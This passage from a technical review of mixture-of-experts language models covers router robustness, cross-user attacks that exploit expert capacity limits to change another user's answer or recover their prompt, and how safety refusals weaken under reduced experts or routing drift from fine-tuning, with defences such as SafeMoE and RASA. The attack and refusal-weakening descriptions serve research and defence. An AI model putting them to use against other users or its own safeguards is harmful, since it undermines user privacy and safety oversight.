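2. A small added network reads the token's vector $x$. It predicts a correction $\Delta(x)$ to the scores and a matrix $L(x)$, which describes how uncertain the scores are and which of them tend to rise or fall together.
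3. The model draws 35 random versions of the scores, $\tilde s=s+\Delta(x)+L(x)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise.
4. It applies softmax to each version and averages the resulting probabilities.
5. It runs the $k$ experts with the highest averages, so it uses as many experts as before.

Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty proportional to

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(\|\Delta\|^2+\|L\|_F^2-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln L_{ii}-N\Bigr)$$

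for $N$ experts. The penalty is zero when there is no correction and every score has independent noise with a variance of 1. It therefore keeps the new router close to the old one and stops the uncertainty from shrinking to nothing.

Averaging over noise doesn't by itself make a route more stable. If every score had independent noise of the same size, experts with higher original scores would still have higher average probabilities, so the same experts would run. Any improvement must come from the learned correction or from differences in uncertainty between experts.

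Li and Wicker also tested a version that needs less computation. It predicts a temperature $T(x)$ for each token and samples $k$ experts from $\mathrm{softmax}(s/T)$, so a higher temperature makes the choice more random. The table compares both versions with ordinary routers at the largest noise level in their comparison, 0.010, using the Jaccard similarity between the routes with and without noise. "Dropout" means averaging over several runs with parts of the router randomly switched off.

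| Model | Ordinary router | Dropout | Uncertain scores | Learned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.532 | 0.582 | 0.612 | 0.614 |
| Granite-MoE | 0.422 | 0.654 | 0.702 | 0.692 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 0.624 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.702 |

In Qwen1.5-MoE, the share of chosen experts replaced because of noise fell from about 31% to 24%. Simple dropout gave 63% to 83% of the gain from uncertain scores, so the full method isn't needed for much of the benefit. In DeepSeek-MoE, the uncertain-score router was slightly less stable than the ordinary one at the lowest noise level (0.948 compared with 0.956).

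The gain from the learned temperature is puzzling. Dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged, and random selection should make two runs differ more. Using the same random draws with and without noise could explain the gain, but Li and Wicker don't say whether they did.

Li and Wicker tested the method's effects on answers separately, without noise. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is always certain but right only 75% of the time has an error of 0.25. The table shows how results on OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions) changed when the router used uncertain scores instead of ordinary ones.

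| Model | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA calibration error | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 80.4% → 80.2% | 0.127 → 0.014 | 54.2% → 49.0% | 0.190 → 0.030 |
| Granite-MoE | 74.6% → 74.0% | 0.252 → 0.015 | 55.0% → 49.4% | 0.183 → 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 80.2% → 80.0% | 0.168 → 0.054 | 58.2% → 56.2% | 0.212 → 0.038 |

Confidence became much more realistic, but accuracy on the medical questions fell by 2 to 5.6 points. The alternatives in the comparison all changed the router, and none used the simpler standard remedy of rescaling the probabilities of the final answers.

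The predicted uncertainty can also help to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In a Granite model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, it distinguished OpenBookQA questions from medical ones with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for a measure of how evenly the ordinary router spreads its probabilities. A system could use this to decide when to distrust an answer under distribution shift, but it doesn't improve the answer. For noisy inputs, the experiments show only that routing is more stable.

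### Bounding the router's scores

An ordinary router's scores grow in proportion to the length of the token's vector and the length of each expert's vector. L2R, the design from Yang and colleagues, limits the influence of both. It first maps the token to a short vector $q$, with only two dimensions in the main experiments, and gives each expert one or more vectors $k_i$ in the same space. The score is

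$$s_i=\bigl(1+\tanh\|q\|\bigr)\Bigl(1+\frac{\|k_i\|-1}{4}\Bigr)\cos\theta_i$$

with their settings for language models, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $q$ and $k_i$. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1, so the length of $q$ can at most double the score. If $q$ has length 10, $k_i$ has length 5 and the cosine is 0.8, an ordinary dot product gives 40 and this formula gives 3.2. Doubling the length of $q$ raises the dot product to 80 but leaves the bounded score at 3.2.

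The bound limits the size of the scores better than it limits how fast they change with $q$. When $q$ is very short, a tiny change can turn it by a large angle. For example, moving $q$ from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01) can lower a score from about 1 to 0. Yang and colleagues' guarantee on the slope therefore assumes a minimum length for $q$. The top-k choice also still has boundaries, where a small change in the scores can change the selection.

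As described earlier, removing the bound from the two-dimensional router made it fragile. The next table adds the ordinary router, with and without the bound, and the models' average scores on clean benchmarks. The two-dimensional routers here have one vector per expert.

| Router | Top expert unchanged by noise | Similarity of routes | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 0.968 | 39.6 |
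| Ordinary with bound | 98.5% | 0.981 | 41.6 |
| Two-dimensional without bound | 67.3% | 0.831 | 40.3 |
| Two-dimensional with bound | 98.5% | 0.992 | 41.2 |

The bound mostly fixes a weakness caused by reducing the router to two dimensions. Adding it to an ordinary router helps much less, because that router was already stable at this noise level.

The fragile router had a slightly higher benchmark score than the far more stable ordinary one, so more stable routing doesn't always come with better answers. The full L2R design, with 16 vectors per expert, scored 43.3. But these scores are weak evidence, because the models had little training and scored between 23% and 28% on MMLU, which is close to guessing. Yang and colleagues didn't test answers under noise, so their evidence for robustness is only about routing.

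### Ordinary training settings

Robustness can also depend on settings that every MoE model needs, such as expert dropout and the weight of the load-balancing loss. Expert dropout randomly switches off some of the units inside experts during training, so that an expert can't rely on just a few of them.

Chen and colleagues examined both settings in language models, along with different ways of training the router. They conclude that MoE models' robustness is sensitive to these choices, and that with suitable settings MoE models can be more reliable than dense ones. Their robustness tests measure the models' answers, unlike the tests of variational routing and L2R.

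Pavlitska and colleagues also tested a balancing loss based on KL divergence, which did better than the entropy loss under normal training and worse under adversarial training. But they prove that the two losses differ only by a constant, so their gradients should be identical. Unless they gave the losses different weights, the differences in results are probably due to chance variation between runs.

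## How other users' inputs can affect an expert layer's output

Servers usually process many users' requests together in a batch. In a dense model, the other requests in the batch can affect an answer only through small rounding differences. In an MoE, they can affect it much more directly if the system limits how many tokens each expert accepts. Researchers have exploited such limits to change a model's answer to another user's prompt and to recover another user's text, but only in models they had modified to be vulnerable. Several leading open models have no such limit.

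### When an expert is full

Engineers call this limit the expert's capacity. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give its usual form:

$$\text{capacity}=\mathrm{round}\Bigl(\frac{k\,C\,T}{N}\Bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $N$ the number of experts, $k$ the number of experts per token, and $C$ the capacity factor. With $C=1$, there are just enough places for every token if the load is perfectly even.

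Suppose a batch has 16 tokens, half from Ana's request and half from Ben's. The layer has four experts and uses top-1 routing with $C=1$, so each expert accepts at most four tokens. Four of Ana's tokens and two of Ben's score highest for the same expert, which is two more than it can accept. The usual scheme fills the places in batch order. If Ana's request comes first, the expert processes four of her tokens and none of Ben's. If Ben's comes first, it processes two of his tokens and two of Ana's. Ben's answer may therefore depend on the order of the requests, even though his text stays the same.

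Many systems drop a token when its expert is full, meaning the token skips that expert. If the expert would have raised one number in the token's vector from 2.0 to 2.5, the next layer receives 2.0 instead. Attention can then spread the difference to later tokens in the same request. Other systems send the token to the next-best expert with space, as *Slicing and Dicing* explains.

When each token uses several experts, the usual scheme assigns all first choices before any second choices. A request at the front of the batch keeps its first choices but can still lose second choices to the requests behind it.

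The share of tokens a system drops depends heavily on its settings. Fedus and colleagues' models typically dropped under 1% of tokens, but *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports up to about 25% in an image model with top-1 routing and $C=1$.

A capacity limit can also make a model drop tokens when it is processing only one request. *OpenMoE* describes how a text with many line breaks can fill the expert that handles them, so the model drops later tokens that need the same expert. The problem was worse on instruction data, which was unfamiliar to the router and loaded the experts unevenly. Fine-tuning on such data made no significant difference. A capacity limit can therefore make a model less robust to distribution shift.

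### What attackers have achieved

Hayes and colleagues were the first to show that an attacker could exploit the dependence between requests. They used Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of eight experts per token. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert in a batch of 96 tokens. The target was a 12-token prompt asking for the sum of 1 and 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven inputs in the batch. Normally, the most likely next token was "2", with a probability of 25.9%, ahead of "1" at about 20%. With the attacker's inputs in the batch, "1" became the most likely. The change began when one expert reached its limit and did not process one of the prompt's tokens.

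The experiment proves that the dependence can change an answer, but the conditions strongly favoured the attacker:

- The model only narrowly preferred the right answer to begin with.
- The attacker could see the model's output scores, was always in the same batch as the target, and could put the target last. When the target came first, the attack failed.
- The added limit corresponds to a capacity factor of about 1.6. The attack failed at 2 and above, and *Slicing and Dicing* calls 2 a common setting.

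However, Hayes and colleagues used a simple random search, so a better search might succeed at larger capacities. The same inputs also caused an error on one of two other sums the researchers tried.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) later showed that expert-choice routing can leak information between requests. In this method, each expert selects a fixed number of tokens from the batch, instead of each token selecting its experts. Whether an expert selects a token then depends on how that token ranks against other users' tokens, so the output for one request can reveal something about the text of another. Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages completely.

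This attack relied on even more favourable conditions. The secret messages were common English words, which the model read letter by letter. The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its usual router with an expert-choice one, and rounded some internal values to make exact ties more common. The attacker had a full copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could send inputs repeatedly alongside the same secret message.

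The attack needed about 100 queries per letter on average, and many more runs on the attacker's own copy of the model. The number of routes to check on that copy grows as $2^{DN}$ for $D$ layers with $N$ experts each. With eight experts per layer, that is 65,536 routes for two layers and about 4.3 billion for four. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems at present, though they expect others could make it more efficient.

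Puigcerver and colleagues tried to overload the experts of V-MoE, but this gained the attacker little on either the pretraining task or ImageNet. They altered images to increase the classification loss and the load-balancing losses together, and gave the balancing losses the same weight as in training. That weight is usually small, so the search may have been only weakly directed at overloading experts. Their result doesn't contradict that of Hayes and colleagues, who used a different kind of attack and searched for neighbouring inputs that would change one particular answer. General imbalance may do little harm even if losing a place at one specific expert is harmful.

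### Removing the dependence

The simplest solution is dropless routing, which has no capacity limit. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that their attack fails on the ordinary version of Mixtral. A busy expert still takes longer to process its tokens, and *MoEless* (2026) reports that this uneven demand can substantially increase response times. In a dropless system, Ana's request can therefore delay Ben's answer, but it can't displace his tokens from an expert.

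Another solution is to keep a capacity limit but apply it to each request separately. In the example, each expert would accept two tokens from Ana and two from Ben. Both of Ben's tokens would always be accepted, whatever Ana wrote. Two of Ana's would always be rejected, even if Ben needed no places, so this wastes some capacity. Expert-choice routing can be made safe in the same way, by having each expert select tokens within one request at a time. Its safety still matters because *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes the method for a newer kind of language model. In its version with a fixed capacity, an average of 2.7% of tokens per layer went to no routed expert, though shared experts still processed every token.

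Randomising the order of requests makes an attack harder, but one user's input can still affect another's output. With two requests in random order, Ben's tokens still don't get a place in the expert half the time. In a batch of eight, a given request would come last only one time in eight, so an attacker could no longer rely on its position. Hayes and colleagues found that random order, a larger capacity and random selection of experts each stopped their attack, but they don't claim that any of these guarantees protection. For sensitive requests, they suggest running the model twice with different orders and checking whether the answers differ.

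Even without a capacity limit, other users' text can affect which experts process a token if the router considers the whole batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) describes a method that speeds up an existing model by reducing the number of different experts that a batch uses. The method aims to preserve the quality of every answer. Each token keeps a few of its highest-ranked experts, but its other experts can depend on which experts are chosen for the rest of the batch.

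### What current open models do

As far as their published designs show, DeepSeek's models don't drop tokens, so attackers have no dropped tokens to exploit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or in use because its developers keep the load balanced in both. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the same basic MoE design and describes software that makes a token's output bit-for-bit identical wherever the token sits in a batch. That would be impossible if the token's position determined whether an expert processed it.

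Dropless routing may slow training only slightly once a model has learned to balance its experts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on another MoE language model, compared it with a capacity factor of 1.5. Early training steps took about 15% longer with dropless routing, but the gap narrowed as the load evened out. In short tests, quality did not differ meaningfully between capacity factors of 1.0 and 1.5.

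*MiniMax-01* (2025) still used a capacity limit in training to save time, and discarded any tokens above it. A server running the finished model may not do the same, and a company that hosts a dropless model could add a limit or batch-aware routing, so you can't tell from the developer's report how every service behaves.

### Rounding changes with batch size

Even without a capacity limit, the same prompt can get different answers in different batches, and this affects dense models too. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Software often changes the order of addition with the batch size to run faster. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines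 Lab identifies changing load, and therefore changing batch size, as the main reason nearly all language-model services give varying outputs.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured the effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small dense model. Running the same texts in batches of 32 instead of one at a time changed the top-ranked next token at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. Running them one at a time again changed none. All 62 changes occurred among the 4.3% of positions where the leading tokens' scores were less than 0.05 apart. At this rate, a 1,000-token answer would contain about two such changes, and each could alter the rest of the answer.

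An MoE has more places than a dense model where a rounding difference can matter. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses experts in 48 layers for every token, and a rounding difference can change any of those choices if the routing margin is small enough. Other users' text can also affect the rounding, because it changes how many tokens each expert processes at once.

### Whether near-tied routes amplify rounding differences

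Near-tied routes probably amplify rounding differences, but the best evidence for this comes from model compression and training, not from changes in batch size. Routing is also far from the only source of variation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that changing only the software that computes attention altered the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

Experiments with compressed models can isolate the role of routing. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) stored OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B at lower precision and counted how often their most likely next token changed. It then repeated the test with the original router scores, so that the same experts were used and their outputs had the same weights as before compression. Routing accounted for 7% to 15% of the changed tokens at 4 bits and 48% to 66% at 8 bits.

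Routing therefore accounted for a larger share when the numerical errors were smaller. Rounding differences between batches are typically smaller still, so routing could matter a great deal there, but the study didn't test this. The paper also warns that some of the effect at 8 bits may come from exact ties, because the router uses low-precision numbers.

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small MoE models several times from the same starting weights and data, changing only how the work was divided between processors. This changes little except the order in which numbers are added. Early in training, almost all the routing decisions that changed were near-ties. At step 16, the 10% of decisions with the smallest margins were 65 to 130 times as likely to change as the rest.

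By the end of training, the MoE models' predictions differed from each other about 80% as much as if the models had started from different random weights, with both 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. For a dense model with the same active size, the figure was 12% with 32-bit numbers and 58% with 16-bit numbers. All the MoE models were equally good at predicting text, so the rounding differences changed their predictions without making them worse overall.

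Xin increased the number of experts from 8 to 64 while keeping the model's total and active size the same, so each expert was smaller. Routes became less stable, with near-ties rising from 2.7% of routing decisions to 23%. The final predictions differed by about as much as before, perhaps because each expert contributed less to the output.

These figures exaggerate what would happen on a server, where the model's weights are fixed and a changed route can affect only the current answer. In training, a changed route alters the weights, and the differences build up over many steps. Reinforcement learning combines the two settings, because a model generates answers with one program and learns from them with another. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies differences in routing between the two programs as the main source of instability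 for MoE models. Reusing the generation routes in training made learning more stable.

Software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size removes this variation, including any amplification by the router, but it can be slow. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a test in which this mode in SGLang, a popular serving program, cut the throughput of Llama 3 models by up to 52%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34%, apparently an average, compared with 61.5% for the earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. *DeepSeek-V4* reports minimal overhead with software written for the model. The model's first few MoE layers also choose experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity, so rounding can't change the routes there. Consistent rounding wouldn't protect Ben from a full expert, though, because dropping his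 tokens changes the calculation itself.

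## Whether safety training rests on a few experts

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. In some MoE models, refusals weaken when fewer experts run or when fine-tuning changes the routing, even if the model's other abilities barely change. But refusal doesn't seem to depend on only a few experts, and no matched comparison shows that refusals are more fragile in MoE models than in dense ones.

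### How refusal could depend on a route

Suppose that one direction $u$ in a model's internal vectors signals refusal. With the weights $g_i$ and expert outputs $E_i(x)$ from earlier, an MoE layer adds the following to that signal:

$$u\cdot y=\sum_{i\in S}g_i\,u\cdot E_i(x)$$

Refusal is easier to lose by accident when it is concentrated in a few experts, for example when a company fine-tunes the model on an unrelated task and the routes shift. If a layer runs two experts with weights of 0.5 each, and they contribute 4 and 0 to refusal, the layer adds 2. If the router then replaces the first expert with another that contributes 0, the layer adds nothing. If every expert contributed 2, the layer would still add 2 after the replacement.

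*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several 2025 and 2026 studies in which changing the routing or a small set of experts weakened refusals in some open-weight MoE models.

### Running fewer experts to save time

Refusals can also weaken without any retraining. Operators sometimes run fewer experts per token to make a model faster, and they usually check only that its accuracy holds up. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, tested the effect on refusals in nine MoE models, using 472 harmful requests and keeping about two-thirds of the usual experts. When the prompt discouraged refusal, three models answered significantly more of the requests:

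| Model | All selected experts | About two-thirds of them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 50.2% |

These models' MMLU scores fell by less than two points. The percentages come from an automatic judge. Human annotators found a smaller rise for Qwen1.5-MoE (13.6 points) and a rise for DeepSeek-V2-Lite that could be due to chance. Two other models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered fewer harmful requests with fewer experts.

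General damage to the model doesn't explain the rise. A 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet the share of harmful requests it answered was 8.5 points lower than the original's.

The loss of particular experts explains only part of it. The three affected models don't rescale the weights of the selected experts to add up to 1. If the weights are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, dropping the last expert also lowers their total from 0.7 to 0.6. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues separated the two effects. Lowering the weights while keeping every expert increased harmful answers in all three models. Removing experts while restoring the total weight increased them only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In the other two, refusal seems to depend more on the combined strength of the experts than on the ones that were dropped. (Those were always the lowest-ranked experts, so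 the test doesn't show whether the top-ranked ones are essential.)

Most of the change arose while the models read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens. Running all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens kept the rise to 1.3 points or less under the same prompt.

### Routing drift during fine-tuning

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how far fine-tuning shifts the routing of harmful requests. Their measure for a request $x$ at one layer is the KL divergence

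$$d(x)=\sum_i p_i(x)\ln\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i'(x)}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_i'$ are the router's probabilities for expert $i$ before and after fine-tuning. If two experts go from probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the drift is 0.18.

They fine-tuned three MoE models, either on ordinary instructions or on a summarisation task with some harmful examples mixed in. The drift and the share of harmful answers increased in both cases, but more with the harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals without anyone intending it.

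The drift in routing correlated strongly with harmful answers during training, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other, because any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. In the main experiments, fine-tuning changed only the attention weights, not the routers or experts. The routes shifted because the routers received different vectors from attention. The experts received those vectors too, so the changed vectors could have weakened refusals even along the original routes.

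The remedy, SafeMoE, works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, it records the router's probabilities in every layer at the last token of 100 harmful instructions.
2. It fine-tunes the model on the new task as usual.
3. At intervals, by default once per pass through the data, it adjusts the trainable weights to reduce the drift on those 100 instructions.

The recorded probabilities stay fixed. A temperature setting can sharpen both sets of probabilities, which concentrates the adjustment on the top-ranked experts. The table shows results after fine-tuning on the summarisation task, with 500 harmful examples added to 5,000 ordinary ones. Before fine-tuning, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 3% of the test requests.

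| Model | Harmful answers, usual fine-tuning | Harmful answers, SafeMoE | Task score, usual fine-tuning | Task score, SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 62% | 5% | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 49% | 0% | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 70% | 1% | 52.0 | 51.0 |

In five larger models fine-tuned only on harmful examples, SafeMoE reduced the share of harmful answers from 67–84% to 2–8%. Their scores on general questions were at most 0.3 points lower than after the usual fine-tuning, and sometimes higher. In OLMoE, the method added about 2% to the training time.

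SafeMoE also did better than adding safe examples to the training data, which still left 46%, 11% and 25% of answers harmful in the three smaller models. SafeMoE clearly preserves refusals, but it may not do so by preserving routes. To keep the router's probabilities the same, attention has to keep producing similar vectors for harmful requests, and that alone could preserve refusals. The forced-route test suggested earlier for V-MoE could settle this. If sending harmful requests through their original experts restored refusals, the routes would be responsible.

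### Teaching selected experts to refuse

Liang and colleagues address a different problem. They argue that safety training on all of a model's parameters can succeed by sending harmful requests to experts that already refuse, while the experts behind the unsafe answers stay much the same. Their method, RASA, therefore trains experts and routers separately:

1. It pairs two versions of the same harmful request, a plain one that the model refuses and a disguised one that it answers. It discards any pair that doesn't fit this pattern.
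2. For each expert, it subtracts how often the expert runs on the plain versions from how often it runs on the disguised ones. An expert that runs on 40% of the disguised requests and 10% of the plain ones scores 0.3.
3. It trains the highest-scoring experts, roughly 10–15% of the total, to answer the disguised requests with varied refusals. The routers and the other experts stay fixed.
4. It then freezes all the experts and trains the routers to treat the disguised requests more like the plain ones, using the same kind of divergence as SafeMoE.
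5. It repeats the process, for three rounds in total.

The next table compares RASA with the original models and SafeMoE. "Safe answers" is the average over three kinds of disguised request, all of which RASA used in training. The last column shows how often the models refused harmless requests that sound sensitive. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Version | Safe answers | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Harmless requests refused |
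|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Original | 27 | 38 | 62 | 17 |
| OLMoE | SafeMoE | 34 | 34 | 68 | 22 |
| OLMoE | RASA | 99 | 42 | 71 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | 6 | 74 | 94 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SafeMoE | 11 | 75 | 92 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RASA | 100 | 81 | 92 | 24 |

RASA made the models refuse nearly all the disguised requests without a clear loss of ability, but Qwen3 refused almost five times as many harmless requests as before. Training all the parameters made Qwen3 refuse far more of them, between 50% and 97%. After RASA, a third model, Mixtral-8x7B, gave safe answers at least 97% of the time and refused about 19% of harmless requests. SafeMoE's low scores are unsurprising, because it is meant to preserve a model's existing refusals and these models refused few disguised requests to begin with.

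RASA generalises unevenly. After training on only one kind of disguise, one version of Qwen3 resisted that kind every time but gave safe answers just 0% and 6% of the time on the other two. On OLMoE, an extended version of RASA gave safe answers in only about half of the conversations in which an attacker adapted over several turns.

To test their explanation, Liang and colleagues made the trained OLMoE models process disguised requests along the original model's routes. Safe answers fell from about 100% to between 54% and 61% in the models trained on all parameters, but only to between 94% and 96% in those trained with RASA. The safety gained from full training therefore seems to depend on its new routes. But full training had also changed the routes 5 to 9 times as much as RASA had, so restoring the original ones disrupted those models more. Measuring the models' ordinary ability under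 the same forced routes would show how much of the drop was general damage.

Refusal training can also avoid relying on the router by targeting shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) trained small additions to these experts, at most 0.25% of the model's parameters, to make safe responses more likely. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered fell from 61.3% to 8.5%, and average ability fell by half a point. Fine-tuning can still change the shared experts' weights or the vectors they receive, and harmful fine-tuning undid most of the benefit. The model then answered 86.5% of requests, compared with 94.1% without the defence.

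### How correlation can mislead

Experts that run more often on harmful requests may be responding to the topic or wording instead of producing the refusal. RASA's selection has a similar weakness, because a disguised request differs from a plain one in wording and format as well as in how the model responds. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the experts RASA selected were in the first four layers. Hayashi and colleagues found that early routers in another model respond strongly to a token's identity, so many of these experts may simply be the ones that handle unusual text.

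RASA also selected many different experts over the course of training, between 234 and 265 depending on the kind of disguise. The first four layers contain only 256 experts, so it must have selected at least 200 of those at some point. When Liang and colleagues averaged the scores over all batches before ranking the experts, the top 128 were instead spread almost evenly over all 16 layers. The location of the "safety-critical" experts therefore depends on how the scores are averaged.

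They also tested whether these experts cause the refusals. Returning the selected experts to their original weights reduced safe answers from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts reduced them only to 92%. But RASA had trained the selected experts and left most of the others alone, so undoing the training was bound to have a larger effect in the selected ones. The test therefore shows where RASA's additions are, but gives little evidence of which experts were responsible for refusal before the training.

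A more revealing test was to train random experts instead. The models learned to refuse requests in the disguise used in training just as well, but they also refused harmless requests 22 to 72 percentage points more often. Liang and colleagues attribute this success to changes in routing. A simpler possibility is that many different experts can learn to refuse, and that the choice of experts mainly affects side effects such as refusing harmless requests.

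Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared routing counts with a more direct measure, the effect of each expert's output on refusals. In GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE, the two measures were only weakly related, with correlations between −0.35 and 0.32. Experts that stood out in the routing counts affected refusals more than random experts did in GPT-OSS-20B, but not in the other two models.

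The counts covered only the top-ranked expert for each token, which exaggerates specialisation. In GPT-OSS-20B, the top expert has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, and counting all four removes much of the apparent concentration. Marbut and colleagues found that single experts can carry a substantial refusal signal, but that the signal is spread unevenly over many experts and layers. Part of the signal bypasses the experts, and this part seems to grow when the model receives written safety instructions, perhaps because attention has to process them.

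### The missing comparison with dense models

Dense models concentrate refusal too. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a dense model's internal vectors largely controls whether it refuses. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found the same kind of direction in MoE models. When they ran these models with fewer experts, the vector at the end of the prompt moved along this direction towards the harmless side, and harmful answers rose. Part of that rise came from the first generated token, and moving the vector back removed 97% of that part in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE.

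Refusal can also be concentrated in particular layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Refusal transferred mainly through the feed-forward layers, most strongly through layers 8 to 11, and much less through attention. Copying more of the safety-trained layers sometimes made the model refuse less, so the layers' effects don't simply add up.

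Fine-tuning and compression can also weaken refusals in dense models. The results for MoE models therefore show that their refusals are fragile, but not that expert routing makes them more fragile. None of the studies discussed here settles that question by comparing matched MoE and dense models, and the harmful-request scores in *MoE-RBench* are little evidence either way.

Released models differ too much in their safety training to show whether it rests on a few experts. Under the prompt that discouraged refusal, the original MoE models in *SafeStart* answered between 6.6% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 86.9% (Moonlight) of harmful requests.

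A proper test would start with MoE and dense models that had the same training data, the same safety training and similar refusal rates. Researchers would fine-tune them on the same harmless task until they had learned it equally well, then compare how far each model's refusal rate had fallen. Measuring how concentrated the effects of safety training are would require a separate test that disturbs equal shares of the feed-forward output in both models, since removing one expert from an MoE has no direct equivalent in a dense model.
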